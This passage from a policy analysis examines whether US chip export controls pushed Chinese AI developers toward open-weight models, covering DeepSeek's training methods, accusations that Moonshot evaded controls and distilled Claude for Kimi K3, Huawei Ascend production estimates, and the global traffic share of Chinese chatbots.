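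In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) misreads a study of thirty semiconductor companies whose research spending rose. Abiri cites it after a passage on how Chinese companies adapted to the controls, as a sign that controls strengthened the companies they hit. The description matches *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, but the thirty companies in that study are American and allied, not Chinese. Those affected by the October 2022 rule raised research spending by 68% over the next two years, compared with 27% for the rest, a difference Schumacher thinks the AI boom may explain. His figures weaken the worry that lost Chinese sales would cut American research spending, but they have no bearing on Chinese developers.

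### What DeepSeek did with the H800

Critics cite DeepSeek most often, and it has published more than most companies about how it works. Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers after the October 2022 rule. The chip calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed, which is a handicap in training. BIS banned it a year later.

In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s for 57 days, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. The figure covers only the final training run, since DeepSeek excluded earlier research and experiments. Abiri compares it with roughly $100 million for American competitors but notes that DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher.

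The controls explain some of DeepSeek's methods for saving compute better than others. To cope with the slow links between its chips, its engineers wrote low-level code that let the chips exchange data while they were still calculating. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* describes this as countering restrictions with innovation, and a developer with enough H100s would probably have put less effort into it.

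The largest saving probably came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. A small part of the network chooses which "experts" should handle each piece of text, so V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece. Google researchers had worked on this design for years, and the French company Mistral, which could buy any chip it wanted, released an open-weight mixture-of-experts model in December 2023.

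Chinese developers also work hard on quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. At eight bits each, V3's parameters fill about 671 gigabytes, or five H200s. At four bits they would fill three. In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan said that Alibaba and the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI used four-bit numbers, but added that American labs and chipmakers were pushing the same methods. Companies with plenty of chips were making AI cheaper too. According to Stanford figures that Jin and colleagues cite, the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model of 2022, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and the lower-priced model was Google's.

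DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further on reasoning problems. In Nature in September 2025, it put the cost of this extra training at $294,000, using 512 H800s. It also acknowledged using some older A100s, which the 2022 rule had banned from sale to China, in preparatory work.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Critics of the controls see a company that was forced to become frugal, while defenders see evidence that the controls were hurting it. Liang gave other reasons for openness in the same interview. He said that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection, and that the company gives up little by publishing, which earns respect and helps attract good engineers.

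*Whack-a-Chip* describes how Tencent, the Chinese games and internet company, trained its Hunyuan-Large model on Nvidia H20s, which it could buy legally at the time. DeepSeek and Tencent both used Nvidia chips designed to fall just under the export limits. Their results show how well good engineers can use slightly restricted chips, but not what they would do with none. A stricter rule in 2022 might have prevented or delayed DeepSeek's V3.

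### Other reasons for giving models away

Chinese companies faced much the same chip shortage but differed in how open they were. Baidu, the search company, opened its Ernie models only in mid-2025, after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba published the weights of over 100 Qwen 2.5 models in 2024, according to Jin and colleagues, but kept Qwen2.5-Max closed. If Alibaba had published mainly because it lacked the chips to serve customers, one would expect it to have published the largest model, which needs the most chips to run, and sold access to the small ones.

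Alibaba has a business reason to give away its Qwen models, since a developer who starts with a free one may later pay to run it on Alibaba's cloud. Free models also attract people who improve them. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese models with 1,792 versions that other people had adapted, and the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, especially among small models. Chinese models didn't always attract more of this work. One of Alibaba's small models had 207 adapted versions, against 55 for the Llama model of the same size, but at the next size up Llama led by 287 to 33.

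Newcomers have further reasons to publish their models' weights. Few companies abroad would pay an unfamiliar Chinese start-up for access to a closed model, but many will try a free one. Customers who don't trust a Chinese service with their data can also run the weights on their own machines, without sending anything to China. For example, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's app in January 2025, but Italian companies could still download the model. These reasons would apply even if Chinese companies had all the chips they wanted.

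The Chinese government was encouraging open source before the controls began. Jin and colleagues trace the policy to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, and China's 2021 five-year plan promoted open-source communities. Jin and colleagues also note that both countries had policies favouring open-source AI before the chip controls escalated. Beijing has promoted open source more strongly since then. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists a 2025 plan for cross-border open-source communities, and the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai endorsed open-source AI again.

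The controls could still have strengthened a policy that already existed. In operating systems, for example, Huawei developed OpenHarmony, an open system that other companies could build on, after Washington restricted its access to parts of Google's Android. Jin and colleagues similarly see open-weight models as technology that no foreign government can switch off. They point out that the start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot moved from mixed strategies to more open ones while the controls were tightening. But DeepSeek became famous over the same period by publishing its weights, which gave competitors reason enough to imitate it. Most likely, the chip shortage left companies that already had reasons to choose openness with less to lose by publishing their weights. No one knows how many models would have stayed closed without the controls.

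### Where Kimi K3's computing power came from

Defenders of the controls instead say that Chinese models are good enough to spread because their developers got hold of American chips and copied American models, and they conclude that those gaps should be closed. The main example is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot launched in mid-July 2026, promising to publish the weights on 27 July. Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) reports that in Moonshot's own tests, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better overall, and K3 cost a fraction of the price.

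The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that on 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had also used such servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He published no evidence. Buying the servers without a licence would have broken the rules, but renting time on someone else's servers in Thailand may not have, because BIS did not issue its remote access rule until that November.

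A separate report in The Information, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, also says Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including some from the Blackwell generation, to which the GB300 belongs. In this account, Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies because neither had enough Blackwell chips alone, and its engineers improved the connections between the separate data centres. The sources are anonymous, and the account doesn't mention training in Thailand, though Chinese cloud companies can rent machines abroad.

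In November 2026, Bloomberg reported on financing documents that describe a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the servers' owner, a Beijing company that presents itself as a drone distributor, bought them from a business that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. Nvidia and the server maker, Super Micro, say they don't deal with the companies involved. The deal dates from August, after K3 came out, so it can't explain how Moonshot trained K3. It would cover only 256 chips, at the usual eight per server.

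The rent in the documents comes to about $2 million a server, which Bloomberg puts at roughly four and a half times the American rate. A company that pays this much has a strong reason to economise, even though it has found a way round the rules. The controls may therefore encourage frugality even while failing to keep the chips out.

Large numbers of restricted chips seem to reach China. According to Stan, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands have been smuggled into the country. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three likely routes, including direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes.

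If K3 did depend on Blackwell chips, it is poor evidence that scarcity produces good models. It may still support the claim that scarcity leads developers to publish their weights. Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within 48 hours of the launch, as Asianet Newsable reports, and it ran the service largely on H20s. A company that can't serve all its customers loses little by letting others host its model. But Moonshot had published the weights of its K2 model a year earlier, so the demand for K3 doesn't explain why it began doing so. K3 is also not cheap for everyone to run. Moonshot reportedly advises anyone hosting it to connect at least 64 server chips, so most small companies have to pay a cloud provider.

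### Distillation claims and denials

Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Anthropic had complained in February that Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies.

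*White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not replied publicly by 23 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, did reply on X. He wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Other experts objected that nobody had shown any evidence and that copyright does not protect a model's answers. The Chinese government has called earlier accusations of this kind groundless.

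Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Fable supplied most of K3's training, which would have taken far longer than two weeks. They don't rule out a smaller role, because developers usually finish a model with a short stage of training on good examples of the answers they want. The dates also aren't relevant to Anthropic's February complaint, which concerned older models.

K3 also called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider, which cited Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. That suggests K3 learned from text that Claude had written, but it doesn't show how Moonshot got the text. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in early 2025. DeepSeek denied training R1 on OpenAI's answers and said that the web pages it had collected for V3 contained many of them, which V3 could have learned from by accident.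 The same could have happened with K3, though that is harder to believe if Anthropic's figures are right and Moonshot had collected millions of exchanges.

Even on Anthropic's figures, distillation can't have replaced much computing power. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), Moonshot would have gained 3.4 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 4,000 times as many. Copied answers can teach a model to write code or use tools and save its developer a lot of research, but the developer still needs chips to train the rest of the model.

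Moonshot seems to need more Blackwell chips. The Information reported in late July that the company was looking for them to train a much larger successor, Kimi K4. Chip controls can slow such a successor, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out, but they can't stop a company from publishing weights it has already trained.

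## Whether China makes enough AI chips to sell them abroad

Moonshot's search for Nvidia chips is evidence against the idea that Chinese chipmakers will soon supply the rest of the world. Chinese AI companies would likely get Chinese chips before foreign buyers, and in 2026 they were still short of them. Chinese chipmakers could still supply other countries later, if they begin to make more chips than Chinese customers want.

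Most of the evidence concerns Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) attributes to Huawei about three quarters of the compute that Chinese chipmakers have produced. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, now makes the Ascend processors. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the main Chinese source of high-bandwidth memory.

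### How analysts estimate output

Huawei says little about its output, so analysts estimate it from what its suppliers' factories can do. A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit, called dies, on a wafer, which is a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. The share of dies that work is the yield. Huawei's recent Ascend chips join two processor dies in one package with their memory. So the number of finished chips is the number of wafers, times the dies per wafer, times the yield, divided by two, unless there is too little memory for them all.

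Yield falls quickly as dies get bigger, because one defect can ruin the whole die it lands on. In a 2026 study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI, an American research group, gives the example of a defect rate at which 70% of phone-chip dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, but only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres do. At that rate, about 18% would work at 665 square millimetres, the size of each die in Huawei's Ascend 910C, and 35% at 400, the size in the newer Ascend 950. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so one wafer would give about 25 finished 950s but only seven 910Cs. This is probably why Huawei shrank the die.

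SMIC has the capacity to make many Ascend 950s. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. On the example's figures, a fifth of that would be enough for 2.7 million Ascend 950s a year. Patel and colleagues concluded that memory was already limiting Huawei's production and that the supply of processors would soon stop limiting it.

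High-bandwidth memory is hard to make because it consists of thin memory dies, usually stacked eight or twelve high, with thousands of tiny wires running up through them. A fault in one layer or joint can ruin the whole stack.

The table estimates how many finished chips the memory could supply in 2026. CXMT's wafer figure comes from SemiAnalysis via Epoch AI. The other wafer figure and the adjustments for timing and Huawei's share are Epoch AI's own. The usable share comes from a December 2026 article in the Hindustan Times, which reports that only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory, is usable because of manufacturing problems. The 500 dies per wafer is an assumption based on the usual size of an HBM3 die, a little over 100 square millimetres.

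| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| CXMT's memory wafers at the rate expected for December 2026: 30,000 a month for 12 months | 360,000 |
| Cut to a quarter, because CXMT reaches that rate only in December and a wafer takes five months to become a chip | 90,000 |
| Huawei's 75% share, plus 9,000 wafers from a smaller maker, XMC | 76,500 |
| Memory dies, at 500 per wafer | 38.3 million |
| Usable dies, at one in five | 7.7 million |
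| Stacks, at eight dies each | 956,000 |
| Chips, at four stacks each | 239,000 |

Epoch AI's model gives about 240,000 chips. The close match is partly luck, since two of the inputs are round numbers from elsewhere. The result is also sensitive to CXMT's yield and wafer output. If CXMT could use two dies in five, the same wafers would give Huawei enough memory for 480,000 chips. If CXMT ran 30,000 wafers a month for a full year with no improvement in yield, Huawei would have enough for about 950,000. However, later Ascend chips are due to carry much more memory each, so the number of chips will grow more slowly than the supply of memory.

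### Why the forecasts for 2026 disagree

Published forecasts for Huawei's 2026 output range from 250,000 to 2 million chips. Some measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak processing power of one Nvidia H100.

| Forecast | Date | Huawei's output in 2026 | Share of American output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, using only Chinese-made memory | September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs | not given |
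| Huawei's plans, according to Bloomberg's sources | September 2025 | 1.6 million dies | not given |
| McGuire, middle case | December 2025 | 1 million chips | not given for 2026 |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 2 million chips | 4% of Nvidia's compute |
| Institute for Progress | December 2025 | given only as a share | 1% to 2% of US production |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | under 4% of Nvidia's compute |

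Estimates disagree partly because some count dies and others count chips. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News, describes a plan for 600,000 Ascend 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a later chip with four. The plan's 1.6 million dies would make only 700,000 chips.

The lowest forecast is also closer to Epoch AI's than it looks. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory to support 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to support 240,000. The rest of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects use other memory. About 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use up foreign memory, mostly bought before the December 2024 rule, and about 80,000 rely on smuggled memory. Patel and colleagues thought the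 slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and for serving users on a large scale. Huawei probably used it anyway, in a chip meant for the part of inference that reads the user's text, where memory speed matters less.

By this breakdown, about two fifths of the compute Huawei makes in 2026 depends on foreign memory that is either smuggled or drawn from a stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to run out by the end of the year. Huawei's output could therefore stall even as CXMT expands. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

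Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who signed the letter urging senators to close the remote access gap, built two scenarios in *China's AI Chip Deficit* because estimates for 2025 varied so much. His high case assumes that Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, which he calls double the highest public estimates. But Patel and colleagues had put the figure at 805,000 three months before his paper, and Epoch AI now puts it at 800,000, so his high case for 2025 looks like an ordinary estimate. The US Commerce Department had said 200,000, which Patel and colleagues called far off. They counted nearly 3 million dies that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made for Huawei in breach of the controls.

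Even with this correction, Huawei does not look like a rival to Nvidia. McGuire's high estimate puts Huawei at only 5% of Nvidia's compute in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes selling China advanced chips, uses all American production as the baseline and gets lower shares. McGuire and the Institute want strict controls, and Patel and colleagues call for tighter enforcement, so none of them is neutral. But Bloomberg's figures, which come from people familiar with Huawei's plans, also point to fewer than a million high-end chips.

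### How Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's

Chip counts understate the gap because each Ascend does less work. The TPP figures below are based on the makers' advertised speeds, and all but the H100's are rounded. Memory speed is in terabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed | Memory size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 3.35 | 80 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (main chip of 2025) | 12,000 | 3.2 | 128 GB |
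| Huawei Ascend 950PR (early 2026) | 8,000 | 1.6 | 128 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | 8,000 | 4.0 | 96 or 144 GB |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 54,000 | 8.0 | 288 GB |

Huawei's 2026 chips have less processing power than its 2025 chip. McGuire thinks this may mean that Chinese factories can't make powerful chips in volume, and that TSMC made most or all of the earlier ones. Epoch AI's explanation, that Huawei chose smaller dies to waste fewer of them, also suggests that Chinese factories have trouble making powerful chips in volume.

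Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their advertised speeds suggest. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C did about 60% of the work of an Nvidia H100, although its advertised speed implies more than 75%. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and developers struggle to get full use from the hardware. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete the training and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. That may be changing, as a Wall Street Journal article of November 2026, carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips.

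Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and Huawei has announced a system with 8,192. This approach uses more electricity, floor space and scarce chips. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei could build only about 600 of the largest systems by 2027.

A buyer in Jakarta or Riyadh may not need the best chip, though. Inference often depends more on memory speed than on processing power, and Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory speed. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 would give 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar. A buyer who mainly wants to run an open-weight Chinese model could find the Ascend a reasonable purchase, if Huawei's price is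 near that guess and the software works. So Huawei's exports are limited less by the quality of its chips than by the number it can make.

### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese-made chips supply only a minority of the compute that Chinese companies use. In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, added up four sources of compute and got a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The next day, a ChinaTalk colleague who had not seen that total estimated how much compute China would need for its known AI work and also got about 2.8 million. The colleague warns that both estimates could contain errors that happen to cancel out.

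| Source of compute | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | Share | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32% | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 16% | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

The Institute for Progress gives a different split, with remote access supplying nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to a December 2026 Hindustan Times article. The article doesn't explain how the Institute calculated these shares, so it's hard to tell whether the Institute found less rented compute than ChinaTalk did or counted more compute from other sources.

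ChinaTalk can count legal imports and Chinese output from company reports, and it is most confident about the imports. Its estimates of smuggling and remote access are mostly guesswork. For smuggling, ChinaTalk started from a CNAS (2025) estimate of about 140,000 chips in 2024. It then simulated 2025 with 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, and the median result was 240,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate rose to 312,000 after prosecutors described a single plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI separately traced how chips leave legitimate suppliers and how dealers resell them inside China. It estimates that 660,000 were smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

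Trade records also suggest that smuggling is substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

By ChinaTalk's count, the November 2026 remote access rule therefore threatens China's largest single source of compute. Chinese companies rent 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, more than Huawei will make in 2026. If the rule took away even half of them, replacing them with Chinese chips would take more than half a year of Huawei's production. Critics can fairly say that the rule will send customers to Huawei, but those customers are Chinese and will compete with foreign buyers for the same chips.

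### What Huawei has sold abroad

The foreign sales that reporters documented in 2025 were small. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered its older Ascend 910B to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The offers were for a few thousand chips at most, and Huawei had not closed a deal. Malaysia distanced itself from a project that would have used Ascend chips, and Patel and colleagues credit the American controls for that.

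In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. Chinese companies do use large clusters in Southeast Asia, but the ones they rent contain mostly Nvidia chips owned by others, such as the American company Oracle or Singapore's Aolani Cloud. McGuire's finding doesn't cover Ascend chips that a foreign government or telecoms company bought for its own data centre. It also predates most of Huawei's 2026 output, which is nearly double that of 2025, so it can't show what Huawei sold abroad in 2026.

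Huawei could sell small numbers of AI chips abroad if Beijing wanted it to. Ten thousand Ascend 950s would be less than 1% of its 2026 output and would give the buyer about 5,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a respectable national AI centre. A few such deals would let China claim that its whole AI stack had spread abroad.

Supplying a whole region would be harder. The United States planned to sell 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 units to the United Arab Emirates in 2025. McGuire calculates that these would have half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made that year, even using his high estimate of Huawei's production. To match that one order, Huawei would have had to divert half of its output from Chinese customers.

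### When a surplus could appear

Chinese demand for AI chips far exceeds domestic supply. Chinese companies made 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI processors delivered to buyers in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites a late-2025 estimate by the Institute for Progress that, without any American limits, China would buy more than 2 million Nvidia chips over the next year. Huawei's planned 750,000 units of its latest chip fall far short of demand, according to the Wall Street Journal.

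The shortage already affects users. Since mid-November 2026, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot can read to free computing power for training. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortfall could get worse over the next two years.

The Hindustan Times article also gives the forecast that sounds most favourable to Chinese exports. UBS, a Swiss bank, thinks Chinese companies could make close to 90% of the AI processors that China buys in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But this share doesn't measure how much of China's demand is met. If Chinese companies kept making 1.65 million processors a year and foreign supply fell from about 2.4 million to 180,000, the Chinese share would rise to 90% while the country's total supply of new processors fell by more than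 half. UBS presumably expects Chinese output to grow too, but even a 100% share would mean only that China no longer imported chips, and it might still have none to spare for export.

A surplus depends on whether Chinese output grows faster than Chinese demand. As a rough starting point, suppose Chinese buyers wanted 3 million H100-equivalents in 2026, the sum of Huawei's output and the 2 million Nvidia chips, counted as H200s. Epoch AI projects Huawei's output to 2028 and adds a much rougher optimistic case for 2030.

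| Year | Huawei's output (millions of H100-equivalents) | Demand if it grows 50% a year | Demand if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| 2028 | about 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12 to 18 | 15 | 48 |

On these figures, China has no surplus of AI chips before 2030, and it has one in 2030 only if Chinese demand grows by less than about 40% to 55% a year. Growth that slow would be surprising, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to double every year until 2028 and buyers outside China seem ready to take it. Other Chinese chipmakers would bring the Chinese total to about 30% above Huawei's alone, by ChinaTalk's count. The optimistic case also assumes that China will start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, but one of the higher estimates that Epoch AI cites is 1.4 million.

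The other analysts don't give a date for a surplus, but their reasoning suggests when one might come. McGuire thinks Chinese output grows by a roughly constant amount each year while demand multiplies, so the shortage worsens and a surplus gets further away. If UBS is right, China will come close to supplying itself in 2028 and could have chips to spare after that, provided its own buyers have as many as they want by then. Triolo suggests Chinese chipmakers might catch up with demand from 2027, which looks early by comparison.

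### Limits on chips and limits on the machines that make them

Keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei customers, but limits on memory and chipmaking machines restrict how many it can supply. So far the limits on supply have mattered much more. Patel and colleagues think Huawei could have made over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if SMIC had used all its advanced capacity for Ascend processors and there had been enough memory for them. That is about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, more than the 3 million that Chinese buyers might have wanted. On that extreme assumption, China could already have had chips to export. The December 2024 limit on high-bandwidth memory probably did more than any other rule to keep Huawei out of foreign markets.

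The limit would have done even more if BIS had given less warning. BIS announced it on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped China 7 million stacks of memory in the weeks between, out of the 13 million China built up in total. Those 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, roughly two years of Huawei's production at the 2025 rate.

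The limits on chipmaking equipment also have gaps. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (House Select Committee on China, April 2026) found that China was still the world's largest market for this equipment. Japan and the Netherlands often adopt new American limits months later or not at all, and Chinese factories stock up in the meantime. When Patel and colleagues wrote, BIS had not put CXMT on its Entity List, even though CXMT was the company most likely to end Huawei's memory shortage.

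Huawei's longer-term plan uses one such gap in the controls. American, Dutch and Japanese rules keep SMIC from buying the machines that print the finest circuits, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own before 2030. Huawei therefore plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding, and to match the circuit density of chips from a far more advanced factory by 2031. Stacking requires bonding machines, most of which the controls don't cover. The first Ascend chip to use the method is due in 2030, by which time Nvidia will probably have been stacking finer circuits for two years.

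Critics can argue that these limits also backfire, since they encourage China to build its own machines. SiCarrier, a toolmaker with ties to Huawei, has raised $2.8 billion, and another Chinese company, Naura, introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026. But China will take longer to export chips if it has to copy the machines first than if it only has to make the chips. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (June 2026) still names circuit-printing machines and memory as the hard bottlenecks.

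It is less clear how much the ban on Nvidia's chips adds to Huawei's growth. Huawei's share of the Chinese market roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, and Tencent and others plan to spend much more on Chinese chips. Engineers at these companies also improve the software for Huawei's Ascend chips by using it. But the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that Huawei will sell everything it can make either way, so American sales would add to China's compute and do little to slow its chipmaking. That is convincing while the shortage lasts. If Huawei ever has more chips than Chinese buyers want, competition from Nvidia in China would start to hurt it.

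Selling China more American chips could let Huawei export its own sooner. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of compute that its own chipmakers could not produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. If H200s supplied Chinese companies, Beijing could send Ascend chips, perhaps with subsidies, to countries looking for an alternative to American cloud companies. Beijing has so far kept H200s out, so Chinese buyers depend on the same Ascend chips that Huawei would need to export.

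## Which countries' AI the world uses: traffic, tokens and downloads

Huawei has sold few AI chips abroad, but foreigners can use Chinese models without Chinese hardware, so the models may have spread much further than the chips. Researchers mostly measure this by counting visits to chatbot websites, tokens that developers send through a marketplace called OpenRouter, or downloads of model weights. The Chinese share ranges from about 6% to more than half, depending on the measure and the date.

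### Visits to chatbot websites

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, covers monthly visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services. The visit figures are estimates by Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic. The preface gives the period as April 2024 to May 2025, but the data run to August 2025.

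Chinese AI services received 136 million visits in December 2024, about 3% of the total. In February, after R1 came out, they received 763 million, or 13%. Their share then fell to about 6% by August, when American services had about 93% of 8.2 billion visits. On these figures, visits to Chinese services fell by roughly a third between February and August, to about half a billion, while visits to American services grew from about 5 billion to 7.6 billion.

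Part of the American growth came from a new image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025. The Chinese decline also fits Rhodium Group's explanation that DeepSeek lacked the compute to serve its new users.

The 6% probably overstates the Chinese share abroad, because the 135 countries include China. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank paper (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), uses data from another traffic company, Semrush, on the 60 most visited AI tools. ChatGPT had 77% of visits in April 2025. DeepSeek drew a third of its users from East Asia, while Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, got more than 90% of its use in China. Semrush covers China poorly, so Chinese services have more users than the paper shows, but most of the uncounted users are probably in China.

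Wang and Siler-Evans found that the Chinese share rose in every country after R1, from 5.1% to 35.3% in Yemen and from 0.4% to 4.4% in the United States. It passed 10% in 30 countries and 20% in 11, though these counts appear to include China and Hong Kong. The largest gains were in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America, and the smallest were in Europe, Australia, and East and South Asia.

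Poorer countries tended to have higher Chinese shares, but the link was weak. The correlation with income per person was −0.25, so income accounts for about 6% of the variation between countries. Many of these markets are also very small. The World Bank paper found that the average internet user visited AI tools 1.9 times a month in high-income countries and 0.08 times in low-income countries. If 4.4% of visits in a high-income country went to Chinese services, as in the United States, the average internet user there would visit one about once a year. At Yemen's share of 35.3%, the average internet user in a low-income country would visit one about once every three years.

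### Why people chose Chinese services

Wang and Siler-Evans considered whether price, language support or diplomacy explained these gains, and rejected all three. Price probably matters little to people who visit chatbot websites, because the main services all have free versions and about 98% of ChatGPT users don't pay. Chinese models have caught up in the number of languages they claim to support, with 119 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 111 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chinese embassies had published 401 announcements of AI cooperation by May 2025, against 304 from American embassies, but Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that diplomacy affects which chatbot people use at home.

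They conclude that performance had been the main barrier, and that people tried Chinese services once R1 performed nearly as well as the American models. The timing fits, but they reached this conclusion mostly by ruling out other explanations. They could have checked, for instance, whether Chinese services gained more in the countries with the most embassy announcements, but they report no such test.

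They also didn't test whether people had access to the American services. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, where Chinese services made some of their largest gains. Yet Russians barely used Chinese chatbots before R1 either, so a lack of legal access wasn't enough to make them switch without a good alternative.

The RAND data leave out phone apps, models that people run on their own machines, and access that companies sell directly to developers. Wang and Siler-Evans say leaving out self-run models probably understates the Chinese share, because the leading American models were mostly closed. The data also end before Chinese models took the lead among OpenRouter's developers in 2026.

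### Tokens on OpenRouter

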